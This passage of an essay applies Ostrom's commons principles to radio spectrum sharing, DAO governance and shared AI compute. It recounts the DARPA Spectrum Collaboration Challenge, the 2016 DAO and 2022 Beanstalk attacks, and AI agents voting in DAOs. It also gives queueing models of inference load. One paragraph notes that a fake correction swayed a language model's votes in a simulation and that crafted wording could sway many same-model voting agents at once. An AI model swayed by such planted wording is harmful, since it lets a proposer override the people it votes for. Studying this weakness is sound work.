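Dynamic spectrum access extends the idea to licensed bands. A radio uses a frequency while the licence holder is silent and leaves when the licence holder returns, so it has to detect the return quickly. In *Twinning Commercial Radio Waveforms in the Colosseum Wireless Network Emulator*, Villa, Uvaydov and colleagues (2023) tested a cellular network that monitored for radar. It was right 88% of the time on average and took 137 milliseconds to detect a signal. Accuracy was above 90% when the radar signal was stronger than the noise. Missing a radar signal may be dangerous, so it is a more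 serious error than a false alarm, which only wastes some capacity.

### Fifty radios in a room

In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. Teams had to build radios that could share a band with their rivals' radios, with nobody assigning frequencies. Matches took place in Colosseum, an emulator with 128 software-defined radios, which process signals using code that engineers can change. The signals travelled through wires to a machine that altered them as distance and obstacles would in the open air.

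Five teams of ten radios played in each match. Each radio received streams of data to send to its teammates, and each stream had a required speed, a maximum delay and a point value. A team earned a stream's points for every second the stream met its requirements, once it had met them for several seconds in a row.

The networks could also exchange messages over a separate, slow channel in a common language, the CIRN Interaction Language. CIRN stands for "collaborative intelligent radio network", DARPA's term for a team's ten radios. According to *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), a competitor's paper, the networks reported the frequencies they were using, their positions and their transmit power. They also reported their scores.

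In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), Zylinium, a three-person start-up that finished third, explained how its radios used this information. In the first year, each radio looked for quiet channels on its own, and the ten radios' transmissions were scattered across the band, leaving rivals few usable gaps. Later, one radio collected all ten radios' measurements and the rivals' reports, and used positions and power levels to estimate how strongly each rival's signal would reach each teammate. It then sent out a short list of allowed channels, and each radio chose from the list by listening. This left larger gaps for the other teams. The networks therefore shared the band better when each coordinated its own radios, even though nobody was in charge of all the networks.

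Zylinium compared its system with and without the part that used rivals' requests, and reported a "huge performance improvement" from using them. The report plots the improvement but gives no percentage, and the test covered only one team's design. The result still supports the idea that sensing alone misses useful information, since a radio can hear a transmission only once it has started but can learn of it earlier from a request.

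### A score that depended on the weakest team

DARPA gave teams a reason to leave gaps in the spectrum for one another. In any second when any of the five teams scored below a set threshold, all five received the lowest team's score. Otherwise, each team received its own score.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams earn 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40. Because the weakest team is below the threshold, all five score 40. If the leader gives up some spectrum and drops to 70, and this lifts the weakest team to 55, the leader scores 70 instead of 40. But the rule guarantees only a minimum, so once all five teams are above 50, the leader can gain by taking spectrum back until the weakest is close to 50 again.

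The two strongest accounts from competitors differ on how well this worked. The paper on frame errors says that "no team can win simply by being greedy". Zylinium agreed about the early rounds, but found that the final rewarded greed. In the five knockout rounds, teams added up their match scores and the lowest left the competition, so a team that ruined its own match fell behind teams in other matches. In the last round, however, the five remaining teams played every match together, and only their rank in each match counted. An aggressive team that pushed a rival below the threshold could do no worse than draw.

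Zylinium added an aggressive mode because, it wrote, it had made "a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight". When the weakest team reached 75% of the threshold, Zylinium's radios spread across more spectrum and avoided only the channels of struggling teams. In one 20 MHz practice match, Zylinium's use jumped from 7 to 17 MHz whenever the weakest team briefly did well, then fell back when that team's score dropped. This expansion may have caused some of those drops. The winning team, GatorWings from the University of Florida, had a similar feature called "Competition Mode", according to the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

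The players therefore behaved differently when the scoring changed, although the radios, the band and the common language stayed the same. The messages helped teams find gaps, but a radio could not use them to agree to take less next time if its rival did the same. Ostrom's laboratory players made such agreements when they talked.

### Better than fixed allocation?

At the final in Los Angeles in October 2019, GatorWings beat MarmotE, a team from Vanderbilt University, by one point and won $2 million. DARPA (2019) announced that collaborative radios had outperformed fixed, human-planned allocation. The programme manager, Paul Tilghman, had already claimed this after the second preliminary event (DARPA 2018). In some of the final's matches, according to IEEE Spectrum, the five teams sent at least three to four times as much data as today's rigid allocations allow.

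A large gain is plausible, because a fixed allocation gives a network its share of the band even when it has nothing to send. But these were selected matches, and neither account gives an average for all matches. DARPA also ran the contest, chose the scenarios and announced the success. The result is also weak evidence about machine learning, because GatorWings used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose among unused parts of the spectrum, while Zylinium relied mostly on hand-written rules and standard optimization.

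The final also included older radio systems that were sensitive to interference. Zylinium claimed "flawless co-existence" with them. When one reported too much interference, nine of the ten Zylinium radios stopped transmitting and the tenth sent only brief status messages. When another transmitted on a regular schedule, the radios learned its pattern and transmitted during the pauses. Five copies of Zylinium's network shared the spectrum in the hardest of these scenarios and all passed the threshold, but they all had the same design, as did the agents in most of the language-model fisheries.

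### Three tiers and a database

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) in the United States coordinates radios through a central database instead of having them negotiate with each other. It covers 150 MHz of spectrum, from 3.55 to 3.7 GHz. Navy radars have first claim, followed by companies that bought priority licences, and then general users, who pay nothing for access but have no protection from one another's interference.

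A base station registers its position with a spectrum access system, a database service that grants it a channel and a power level. When sensors along the coast detect radar, the system moves other users off the affected frequencies. Because the database records where stations are, it can prevent collisions between stations that cannot detect each other, which listen-before-talk cannot do. This requires every station to register and stay in contact with the database.

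The FCC authorized six companies to run access systems, so the band has several formally independent managers under one set of rules. However, Federated Wireless had about 85% of the market in June 2026, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026). Google, which built the first prototype, stopped accepting customers that month and will close its system in June 2027. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) quotes Michael Calabrese of the think tank New America, who helped propose the scheme in 2012 and is sure that Google never expected much profit from the service, especially with several competitors. Monitoring uses resources here, as it did in the simulations by Pitt and colleagues, and competition between monitors seems to have left little money to pay for it.

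### Ostrom's principles on the air

In *Spectrum anarchy*, Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues (2020) simulated users of the 1,695–1,710 MHz band to test whether they could manage it without government. The users' norms, rules and enforcement came only from repeated dealings with one another. The researchers found that self-governance can work, and they identified conditions under which it would probably make the allocation of rights more efficient. Economists in the tradition of Ronald Coase would instead prevent overuse by giving out private rights, but a government agency still has to assign them.

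A simulation can show that such an order is possible, but not that real operators would create one. The requirement of repeated dealings is also hard to meet. *Emergence of Techno-Social Norms in Cognitive Radio Environments* argues that social norms depend on identity, and radios often lack a lasting one. Two phones in a railway station may never be in range of each other again, whereas two phone companies with neighbouring masts will deal with each other for decades.

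The table compares the three real systems with Ostrom's principles. The matches are approximate because none of the designers set out to follow her list.

| Principle | DARPA challenge | CBRS | Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | DARPA chose the teams and the band | Base stations register in one of the tiers | Anyone may join with a low-power device |
| 2. Fit with local conditions | Radios picked channels from local measurements | Access systems assign channels by location | Devices respond to what they hear |
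| 3. Users can change the rules | No | Users can lobby the FCC | Engineers, mostly from industry, vote on the standard |
| 4. Monitoring | Radios reported their use, and DARPA counted the data delivered | Access systems and coastal sensors | Devices hear traffic but don't look for cheats |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A low score for everyone at once | An access system can withdraw a channel | None |
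| 6. Cheap settlement of disputes | None between radios | Access systems first, then the FCC | None beyond changing channel |
| 7. Right to organize | DARPA granted it | The FCC granted it and could revise it | The FCC leaves the bands open |
| 8. Layers | Radios in teams, teams in a match | Stations, access systems, FCC | Devices around a router, with nothing above |

In the DARPA challenge, each team adapted its network to local conditions and organized it internally, and DARPA supplied nearly everything else. The common language worked partly because DARPA required each team to show, in order to qualify, that its reports matched its actual transmissions. Zylinium passed with an error of 17% on one measure (the limit was 39%) and 5% on another (the limit was 17%). Even so, some teams misreported their positions, and Zylinium had to cap the implausible distances. In one match a team stopped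 reporting its score, so Zylinium's radios no longer treated it as a team to protect.

The penalty is the weakest part of the design compared with Ostrom's cases. A village fines the person who took too much wood, but DARPA's scoring rule penalized all five teams, including the one that a greedy rival had pushed below the threshold. The radios could not fine an offender, and jamming it in retaliation risked lowering everyone's score. The teams also had no way to vote on a better rule when they saw how the final would reward aggression, whereas Pitt and colleagues' simulated agents could choose how to share their pool.

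Wi-Fi has even less enforcement, but it has lasted because ordinary users can't easily cheat and power limits keep most interference local. CBRS comes closest to meeting all the principles, though the FCC and the access systems, not the users, carry out most of them.

### Sharing in 2026

By June 2026, CBRS had more than 442,000 devices in operation, according to a report commissioned by groups that favour the band. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 96.3% of CBRS radios used the free tier in July, based on data from one access system. Users include rural internet providers, cable companies and factories with private networks.

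But counting radios doesn't show how much of the band they use. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage* (2026) reports that Arpan Sura, an adviser to the FCC's chairman, doubted that the number of devices was a good measure and asked for a quantitative definition of success. A former official suggested driving around to measure how much capacity was in use.

The large mobile carriers would rather have exclusive licences, which allow higher power. Verizon spent nearly $2 billion on priority licences in 2020 and has proposed a new class of much more powerful devices. AT&T has suggested moving the current users elsewhere and auctioning the band. The FCC has asked for comments on higher power, and a 2025 law requires it to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and doesn't exempt CBRS. In Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026), Andy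 Clegg, who helped to create the system at Google, objects that stronger signals would spill into neighbouring channels, which the access systems cannot handle. Higher power would also enlarge the zones around radars and priority users where general users might have to stop transmitting. This is a problem of Ostrom's seventh principle, because the FCC can end the arrangement even if the users manage the band well.

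In other bands, the FCC still favours auctions. In July 2026 it approved rules for auctioning 160 MHz of the upper C-band, with new services to start in December 2030, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026). *The Perfect Way to Manage Spectrum* instead recommends central control only for public services, with increasing self-regulation in commercial bands.

Radios that negotiate directly, as in DARPA's contest, still seem to be mostly a research subject. Tilghman said at the time that the technology was not ready for the market, and an FCC official warned that rival companies might not want to reveal how they use their networks. Colosseum moved to Northeastern University, where researchers use it to test spectrum sharing without risk to real radars. *Colosseum* (2024) describes experiments in which a cellular network vacates CBRS frequencies when a radar appears.

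*From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026) proposes SPECTRA-GOV, software that turns spectrum rules into automatic permissions, enforcement and audit records. It has run only in simulations with a simplified model of how signals travel. The paper leaves to later work any tests with operators that behave strategically, as GatorWings and Zylinium did when the scoring rewarded it.

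## Decentralized autonomous organizations

SPECTRA-GOV has enforced its rules only in simulations, but since 2016 groups of strangers have kept real money under rules that software enforces. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that manages a shared treasury by voting, with its rules written as programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so no single operator can alter it. The programs, called smart contracts, hold the money and pay it out when a vote passes. Most large DAOs run financial services, such as Aave, which handles loans, and Uniswap, which runs an exchange.

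DAO members vote with tokens that anyone can usually buy, and each token normally counts as one vote. DAOs rarely give each person one vote, because a blockchain identifies only wallets, and one person can open thousands of them. Under token voting, splitting 100 tokens among 100 wallets gives the holder no extra votes. If each wallet instead got votes equal to the square root of its token count, the same split would raise the holder's total from 10 votes to 100.

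A DAO's treasury resembles a common-pool resource in that a grant to one project leaves less for the others. But unlike Hardin's herders, members can't take from it individually, because money leaves only through its smart contract, so the dangers are bad votes and bad code. Voters' attention is a second shared resource, and every new proposal uses up some of it.

### From a forum post to a payment

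Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens and a treasury of $30 million, and a member wants the DAO to pay a firm $200,000 to check its code. The steps below follow the general workflow described in *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), with typical details and invented numbers.

1. The member posts a draft on the DAO's forum, where others question the price and the choice of firm.
2. Token holders take a trial vote on Snapshot, a website that records signed votes off the blockchain, so voting is free.
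3. A member with at least 1 million votes submits the proposal to the governance contract, including the exact instruction to send 200,000 digital dollars to the firm's wallet.
4. After two days, the contract records how many votes each wallet has. Tokens bought later don't count.
5. Voting lasts a week. The proposal needs more votes for than against, and at least 4 million in favour.
6. If it passes, the contract holds it for another two days. This delay is a time lock, and it lets members look for mistakes or sell their tokens.
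7. Any wallet can then trigger the payment. No treasurer can refuse it.

A DAO's contract carries out the instruction in a proposal even if it differs from what the forum post promised, so if the instruction names the proposer's own wallet, the money goes there. Some DAOs don't execute votes automatically. ParagonsDAO and Illuvium elect seven-member councils through off-chain votes, and the outgoing council must itself transfer control of the wallet.

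### What the code could do for a commons

*When Ostrom Meets Blockchain* (Rozas, Tenorio-Fornés and colleagues, 2021) identifies six features of blockchains that could help communities govern themselves. The last column approximately matches them to Ostrom's principles.

| Feature | What it does | Principles it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Turn a right, such as a vote or an access permit, into something a wallet holds | 1, boundaries; 2, fit between use and contribution |
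| Formal rules that enforce themselves | Apply each rule as written, including any penalty | 4, monitoring; 5, sanctions |
| Automation | Lets contracts do routine work and deal with other contracts | 8, layers |
| Infrastructure with no single owner | Stops one company from changing the rules or shutting the system down | 3, collective choice; 7, right to organize |
| Transparency | Lets everyone read the rules and the payments | 4, monitoring; 6, settling disputes |
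| Trust written into code | Lets groups that don't know each other make binding agreements | 8, layers |

The case is strongest for monitoring. In simulations by Pitt and colleagues, monitoring sometimes used up the resource it was meant to protect, whereas a public ledger records every payment automatically. This covers only activity on the ledger. The contract can confirm that the firm received $200,000, but somebody has to judge whether the firm checked the code properly.

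Rozas and colleagues criticize both enthusiasts who ignore how complex social organization is and critics who assume that democratic governance needs a traditional central institution. They want communities to build their existing social practices into the software, and they don't claim that it can replace a community. The two best-known failures involved groups of investors who had few such practices.

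### The DAO, 2016

One of the first of these organizations was called The DAO. In April and May 2016 it sold tokens for about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The ether was then worth roughly $150 million, and members planned to vote on how to invest it. Members who disliked a decision could leave and take their share into a new "child" organization.

On 17 June an attacker exploited a mistake in this exit procedure. The contract paid a departing member before setting the member's balance to zero. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal, so the contract could pay out the same balance many times. The program moved about 3.6 million ether, worth over $50 million.

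The rules of the child organization kept the attacker from spending the money for about a month, which left time for debate. Some people argued that there had been no theft, because the sale terms gave the code precedence over any description of it and the code had allowed the withdrawals. Others thought that nobody had knowingly agreed to allow them. Ethereum's developers proposed changing the blockchain to move the ether to a contract that would refund token holders. On 20 July, most of the computers running Ethereum adopted the change. A minority of operators rejected it and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic.

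Ethereum has no formal vote on such changes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal process of discussion among users, developers and researchers, with a split as the last resort. The DAO's dispute therefore went to a larger community outside its code, somewhat as local bodies in Ostrom's cases turned to larger ones. But The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so much of that community had a direct interest in the rescue. In 2017, a mistake froze about 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity. A poll of ether holders went against a similar rescue, and the ether stayed frozen.

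### Beanstalk, 2022

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to be worth a dollar. Members earned votes by depositing assets, and new deposits counted at once. A proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after one day. These rules made it possible to attack Beanstalk without a mistake in the payment code.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that would send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. A day later the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which require no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. In the same transaction the attacker deposited the borrowed money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

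This violated Ostrom's first principle, because a stranger held a majority of the votes for a few seconds. Recording how many votes each member has before the ballot opens, as in step 4 of the example, would have kept the loan from affecting the result, but it does not stop someone from buying tokens earlier and keeping them through the vote. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs in which 10 relied on tokens bought on the open market. At Aave, one user bought a large number of tokens just for the voting period of two proposals that would have made the service less stable.

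Low turnout makes such a purchase cheaper. Suppose members of the example DAO usually cast 5 million votes and a token costs $2. An attacker who buys 5.1 million tokens for about $10 million can outvote them and take the $30 million treasury. Buying so many tokens would push up the price, and somebody might notice. At Indexed Finance, one prominent member spotted a hostile proposal and warned the others, and enough voters turned out at the last minute to defeat it.

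### Who votes

In the most recent broad study, Pahari and colleagues examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries as of 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register their tokens before they can vote. On average, holders had registered only 21% of the tokens outside the treasury and staff allocations, and in only four of the 36 had they registered more than half.

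Customers leave many of the other tokens on exchanges to trade. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than members had registered for voting. Customers can't vote with tokens they leave on an exchange, and the exchanges mostly don't vote with them either. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote on Uniswap in 2022, public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

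*Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) found that three voters cast 89% of the votes in the median quarter, based on 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that the largest voter in each Uniswap ballot cast 46% of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, although concentration fell over that period. A review, *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), cites a study of 872 DAOs in which founders, developers and other insiders could decide votes alone in 7.5% of the DAOs on average.

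Tchuente's study also suggests why broad participation is hard to sustain. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, twice as many proposals went with slightly more than twice as many voters. Above nine, twice as many proposals went with only about 50% more voters. Voters may not have had time to read everything. But quarters with many proposals may also have had disputes or crises, so the workload may not be the cause.

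It is not unusual for a company's ten largest shareholders to hold most of the votes, and large shareholders have good reason to pay attention. But under the third principle for governing a commons, most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. These DAOs give that right to almost anyone who buys a token, though few use it. Borrowers and traders who depend on the service without owning tokens have no vote.

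### Defenders' repairs

Supporters of DAOs have proposed remedies for most of these failures, and several have been in use for years. One is delegation, in which token holders lend their votes to someone who follows the proposals, while keeping their tokens and the right to take the votes back. This should raise turnout, but it also moves power to a few delegates. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates held a share of voting power 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At 0x, the only one of the 48 DAOs that lets a wallet split its votes among several delegates, delegation made power less concentrated. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) examines how well delegates represent the interests of the people who choose them.

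Delegates also need a reason to do the work. The Cardano blockchain lets holders of its currency, ada, delegate their votes to registered representatives (DReps). DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November* reports that two of them, representing 601 million ada, will step down and until then abstain on most treasury requests. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, study how to pay representatives. If payment doesn't depend on how they vote, they lose nothing by voting against their own judgement. If only those on a large enough winning side are paid, honest voting can be each representative's best choice when the others also study the proposal and vote honestly. But under the same rule, they may also all do best by voting for whatever they expect to win. Beccuti and Schneider prove that when one answer looks more likely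 from the start, no payment rule makes honest voting strictly best in every case.

Locking tokens deals with purchased votes more directly. In 15 of the 48 DAOs, holders have to lock their tokens before they can vote, and no attacker has bought a majority in any of them. Some also give more weight to longer locks. At Curve, an exchange whose locks last up to four years, 100 tokens locked for one year count as much as 25 locked for four. Pahari and colleagues argue that locking makes an attack unprofitable because the attacker's tokens lose value while locked. But in the earlier example, an attacker who lost the whole $10 million would still gain $20 million, so the deterrent also depends on turnout and the size of the treasury.

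The locking rule was meant to reward long-term members, but most holders would rather be able to sell. Companies such as Convex and Aura therefore lock tokens on their behalf, pass on most of the income and keep the votes. As a result, Convex controls 53% of the votes at Curve, and Aura controls 65% at Balancer, another exchange.

Conviction voting builds up a member's voting weight over time without locking their tokens. In a simple version, a member's weight each day is the number of tokens they have placed behind a proposal plus 90% of their weight from the previous day. A member who keeps 100 tokens behind the proposal approaches a weight of 1,000, while someone who arrives with 900 tokens has a weight of 900 after the first day. A flash loan lasting seconds adds almost no weight. But new members have little influence at first, and urgent decisions take longer.

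Time locks help only if somebody is watching. Beanstalk had a one-day wait, and nobody stopped the proposal. Some DAOs can take later disputes to a court of jurors such as Kleros, which has run on Ethereum since 2018. Jurors deposit tokens for a chance to serve, the program draws them at random, and those who vote with the majority gain tokens from those who don't. An appeal goes to a larger jury, for example seven people instead of three. This is cheap and quick, as the sixth principle recommends. But the payments reward jurors for guessing what other jurors will say, a problem similar to the one Beccuti and Schneider found. The jurors may also know nothing about the group whose dispute they decide, unlike the farmers who judge disputes in Valencia, who know the canals.

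None of these repairs provides graduated sanctions. Code could count offences and increase the penalty, as the program by Pitt and colleagues did, but an offender who opens a new wallet starts with a clean record. DAOs could solve this by checking identities, but the checks may discourage participation. Goldfinch, a lending service, requires an identity check before voting, and members have registered only 0.43% of its tokens.

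### Software agents as delegates

Language models have made it easy to write proposals, which gives voters more to review, and some communities now use the same models to vote. Polkadot is a blockchain whose token holders vote on how to spend its treasury. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, a developer named Karim applied in 2025 to run an AI delegate there as "a social experiment". The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, delegated votes to it. His technical account, *Cybergov V0*, explains that three language models evaluate each proposal separately and a program combines their votes. The delegate abstains if a proposal relies heavily on outside links, because someone could change the linked page after the vote.

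Karim chose three models for the same reason that courts use several jurors. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time. But independence is doubtful, because all three read the same text and probably learned from much of the same data. With each vote, the program records a fingerprint on the blockchain that anyone can use to check the published inputs, outputs and code. This check shows how the program reached a decision but not whether the decision was good, and Karim's account includes no comparison with human voters.

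A larger experiment met opposition on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Its DAO had delegated 7 million of its tokens to a pool run by a group called Event Horizon, to give more small holders a say. In 2025 the group switched to giving each participant an AI agent, which would vote on the person's general wishes until told otherwise. A member of the research group L2Beat, Sinkas, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, asked the DAO to reconsider, and most delegates who gave their reasons there favoured cutting the pool to 100,000 tokens. Many liked the experiment but objected that the DAO had never approved it. One delegation pointed out that the pool had 187 active agents, although barely 18 people had voted the previous December, and asked who controlled the agents. Event Horizon's members also backed the cut, with 189 of 218 votes.

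The delegates used discussion to do what the contracts cannot. One noticed that the pool no longer served its agreed purpose, and most preferred a reduction to full removal, which is close to a graduated sanction. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* has since proposed training models on the votes and reasons of leading delegates. These models could help people draft proposals that will pass, but if they also voted, they would add weight to opinions that already dominate.

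Capponi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often an agent agrees with human voters. They gave GPT-4o-mini 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, along with forum comments, similar earlier proposals, market data and the course of the voting. The agent cast no real votes. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average person who had voted at least five times. It scored almost as well (91.7%) without the comments and the running count. The gap between agent and humans depends on the kind of proposal:

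| Kind of proposal | Number | Humans chose the winner | Agent chose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Three-quarters of the proposals are in the first row, where an agent that always approved would probably have done well too. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used language models to detect which way proposal texts lean. GPT-4o found a leaning in 26,779 texts, and all but 42 leaned towards approval. When a text leaned towards approval, approval won 77% of the time. Capponi and colleagues' data include 156 contested votes, where the winner had at most 60% of the voting power and a delegate could swing the result. In those votes,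 their agent chose the winner only 54% of the time.

Matching the majority is also a weak test of judgement, since the majority may be wrong. Capponi and colleagues therefore checked whether prices rose after the decisions the agent supported. They rose about half the time, much as they did after the decisions people made. Since these were mostly the same decisions, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the agent would choose better.

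Even so, some designers want to remove people from the process. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a DAO that develops in three stages. In the last stage, AI agents score each proposal and the DAO accepts the total without human review. The paper calls the result unbiased, but agents running on one model would share its biases. The fake correction that swung one model's votes in Rehm's fishery suggests that a proposer who found similar wording could sway many agents running on the same model at once. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists as open problems whether a DAO with both human and AI voters would settle into a stable pattern, whether its rules could cap the share of votes that agents hold, and who is liable when an agent's vote causes harm.

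## Compute, inference capacity and shared memory as common pools

A language-model agent draws on a shared resource every time it takes a step, whereas money leaves a DAO's treasury only after a vote. The agent sends text to a model on a server, which computes a reply. This process, called inference, uses capacity that other agents may be waiting for. Agents that work together may also share a budget, a set of tools and a written memory. Some researchers now describe all of these as commons, but the description fits some much better than others.

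### Who is inside the boundary

Computing power, or compute, has one of the two properties of a common-pool resource, because a chip working on one agent's request can do less for the others. But unlike with a common-pool resource, it is easy to keep people out. A provider gives each customer a key, a secret code sent with every request, and its software refuses requests that lack a valid key or exceed the customer's quota. Compute sold this way is a private good, like food or clothing.

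The commons problem reappears when people share an API key. Suppose a laboratory buys a fixed amount of inference for twenty researchers' agents. The provider treats the laboratory as one customer, so as long as total use stays within the quota, nothing stops one agent from using up what the others need. The same problem arises where new accounts are free, as they were on the public data server with its limit of 100 requests an hour.

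*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organization may govern all of them, several organizations may agree on rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Rationing compute gets harder in that order. The laboratory could solve its problem by giving each researcher a separate key. Willis and colleagues motivate their games with a harder case, in which many assistants with different users share one rate-limited service, and everyone's requests slow down if too many assistants use it aggressively.

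Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the problem they found in the shared energy reserve to arise with compute too. But a busy server, like a radio band, recovers as soon as the load falls, so the harm from overuse is delay.

### A queue with room for 100 requests a second

A simple queue shows how large the damage can be. A server handles 100 requests a second on average, each request is worth 1 to its sender, and each second of waiting costs 1. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for the mean delay, in seconds, is 1/(100 − *X*), where *X* is the number of requests sent per second. The net value per second is therefore

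*X* − *X*/(100 − *X*).

One more request adds 1 − 100/(100 − *X*)² to the net value, and this gain falls to zero at *X* = 90. The delay is then a tenth of a second, and the net value is 90 − 9 = 81.

An agent that sends *x* of these requests and cares only about its own result chooses *x* to maximize *x*(1 − 1/(100 − *X*)). As in Ostrom's appropriation game, it ignores the harm to everyone else. Ten such agents together send about 96 requests a second.

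| Who decides | Requests per second | Mean delay | Net value per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, for the whole group | 90 | 0.10 seconds | 81 |
| Ten agents, each for itself | 96.4 | 0.27 seconds | 70 |
| Very many small agents | 99 | 1 second | 0 |

Ten selfish agents lose about 14% of the possible value, which a provider might reasonably tolerate. Very many small agents lose all of it, because each keeps sending requests until another one is worth no more than the wait. The loss depends on the number of independent decision-makers, so a company that runs a thousand agents on its own server can avoid it by setting the load at 90.

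An agreement among the ten to send 9 each would be hard to keep. Each would earn 8.1, but an agent that raised its rate to 14.6 while the others kept to 9 would earn 11.3 and reduce the others' earnings to 6.9 each.

### Quotas, fair shares, prices and auctions

A quota of 9 requests a second per agent gives the best load when all ten agents are busy. If five have nothing to send, the other five may still send only 45 in total, worth 44 instead of 81. Quotas also depend on knowing who owns each account. An owner with two accounts could send 14.6 requests a second within the rules, and if it used both quotas in full, the load would reach 99 and every request would be worth nothing.

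Splitting the server into ten private ones would lower the agents' total earnings to 47, from the 70 they earn by overusing one shared server. Each agent would have a machine that handles 10 requests a second, and would earn the most, 4.7, by sending about 6.8. Small separate queues waste capacity because one machine can be idle while requests pile up at another. Ostrom's herders wasted grass in the same way when they fenced their meadow.

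Fair-share scheduling changes the order of work rather than dividing the server among agents. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, 2026) measures fairness by slowdown, the time a task takes on a shared server divided by the time it would take alone. A two-minute delay gives a one-minute task a slowdown of 3 but hardly affects a one-hour task. Lee found that policies aimed at raw performance often caused long queues. Lee's software, Duru, tracks each agent's slowdown and uses it to decide which requests to admit and when to run them. However, if the scheduler treats every agent equally, an owner can get a larger share of the server by splitting one job among ten agents.

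A price can make each agent pay for the delay it causes. With ten agents, the right charge is 0.81 per request, which reduces the load to 90. But the provider then collects 73 of the total benefit of 81, leaving each agent with 0.8, compared with 7 when they overused the server for free. Unless the provider returns the money or spends it on more capacity, the agents are better off without the charge.

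A provider can also sell priority. Suppose that 50 of the 90 requests lose 3 in value for each second of waiting and the other 40 lose 0.5. If the provider handles requests in order of arrival, the total loss is 17. If the 50 urgent requests can interrupt the others, they wait 0.02 seconds and the rest wait 0.2, so the total loss falls to 7. The average delay is still 0.1 seconds. The provider has to charge for priority, or every agent will mark its requests as urgent.

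Allocating resources by price favors whoever has the most money. To avoid this, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which every user receives the same amount of a special currency, and their agents use it to bid for computing power, priority slots, datasets and tools. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

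Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and the auction offers 10 priority slots and 10 hours of slow overnight computing. Ana values a slot at 3 and an hour at 1, while Ben values a slot at 1 and an hour at 2. If slots and hours cost 10 credits each, Ana buys all the slots and Ben buys all the hours. Her share is worth 30 to her and his is worth 20 to him, compared with 20 and 15 under an even split, and neither would prefer the other's share.

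Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same credits, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent. They suggest credentials, registration and monitoring because equal credits require one account per person. The auction also doesn't determine how much capacity the provider should sell. In the queue, somebody has to decide to sell 90 requests a second and leave the other tenth of the capacity unused.

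| Remedy | Ostrom's principles it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 1, boundaries; 4, monitoring | Wastes capacity when users are idle |
| Fair-share scheduling | 2, fit with each user's needs; 4, monitoring | Someone can gain by splitting a job among agents |
| Price per request or for priority | 2, those who take more pay more | Favors the rich, and the provider keeps the gain |
| Auction with equal credits | 2, fit with each user's needs | Needs verified identities and skilful bidders |

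Monitoring takes little extra work in all four, since the server already counts requests. None of them gives users a say in the rules (the third principle) or a way to settle disputes (the sixth), though a provider could add both. Customers who dislike the rules can do little except switch providers, which helps if other providers have spare capacity.

### Agents on one key

On 15 April 2026, three of eleven coding agents failed while writing test scripts for security flaws. All eleven shared one key to Anthropic's service. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service had enough capacity for all of them, but the connections failed because the requests came too close together. Each failed agent had already used about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure text. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart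 would have prevented all three failures.

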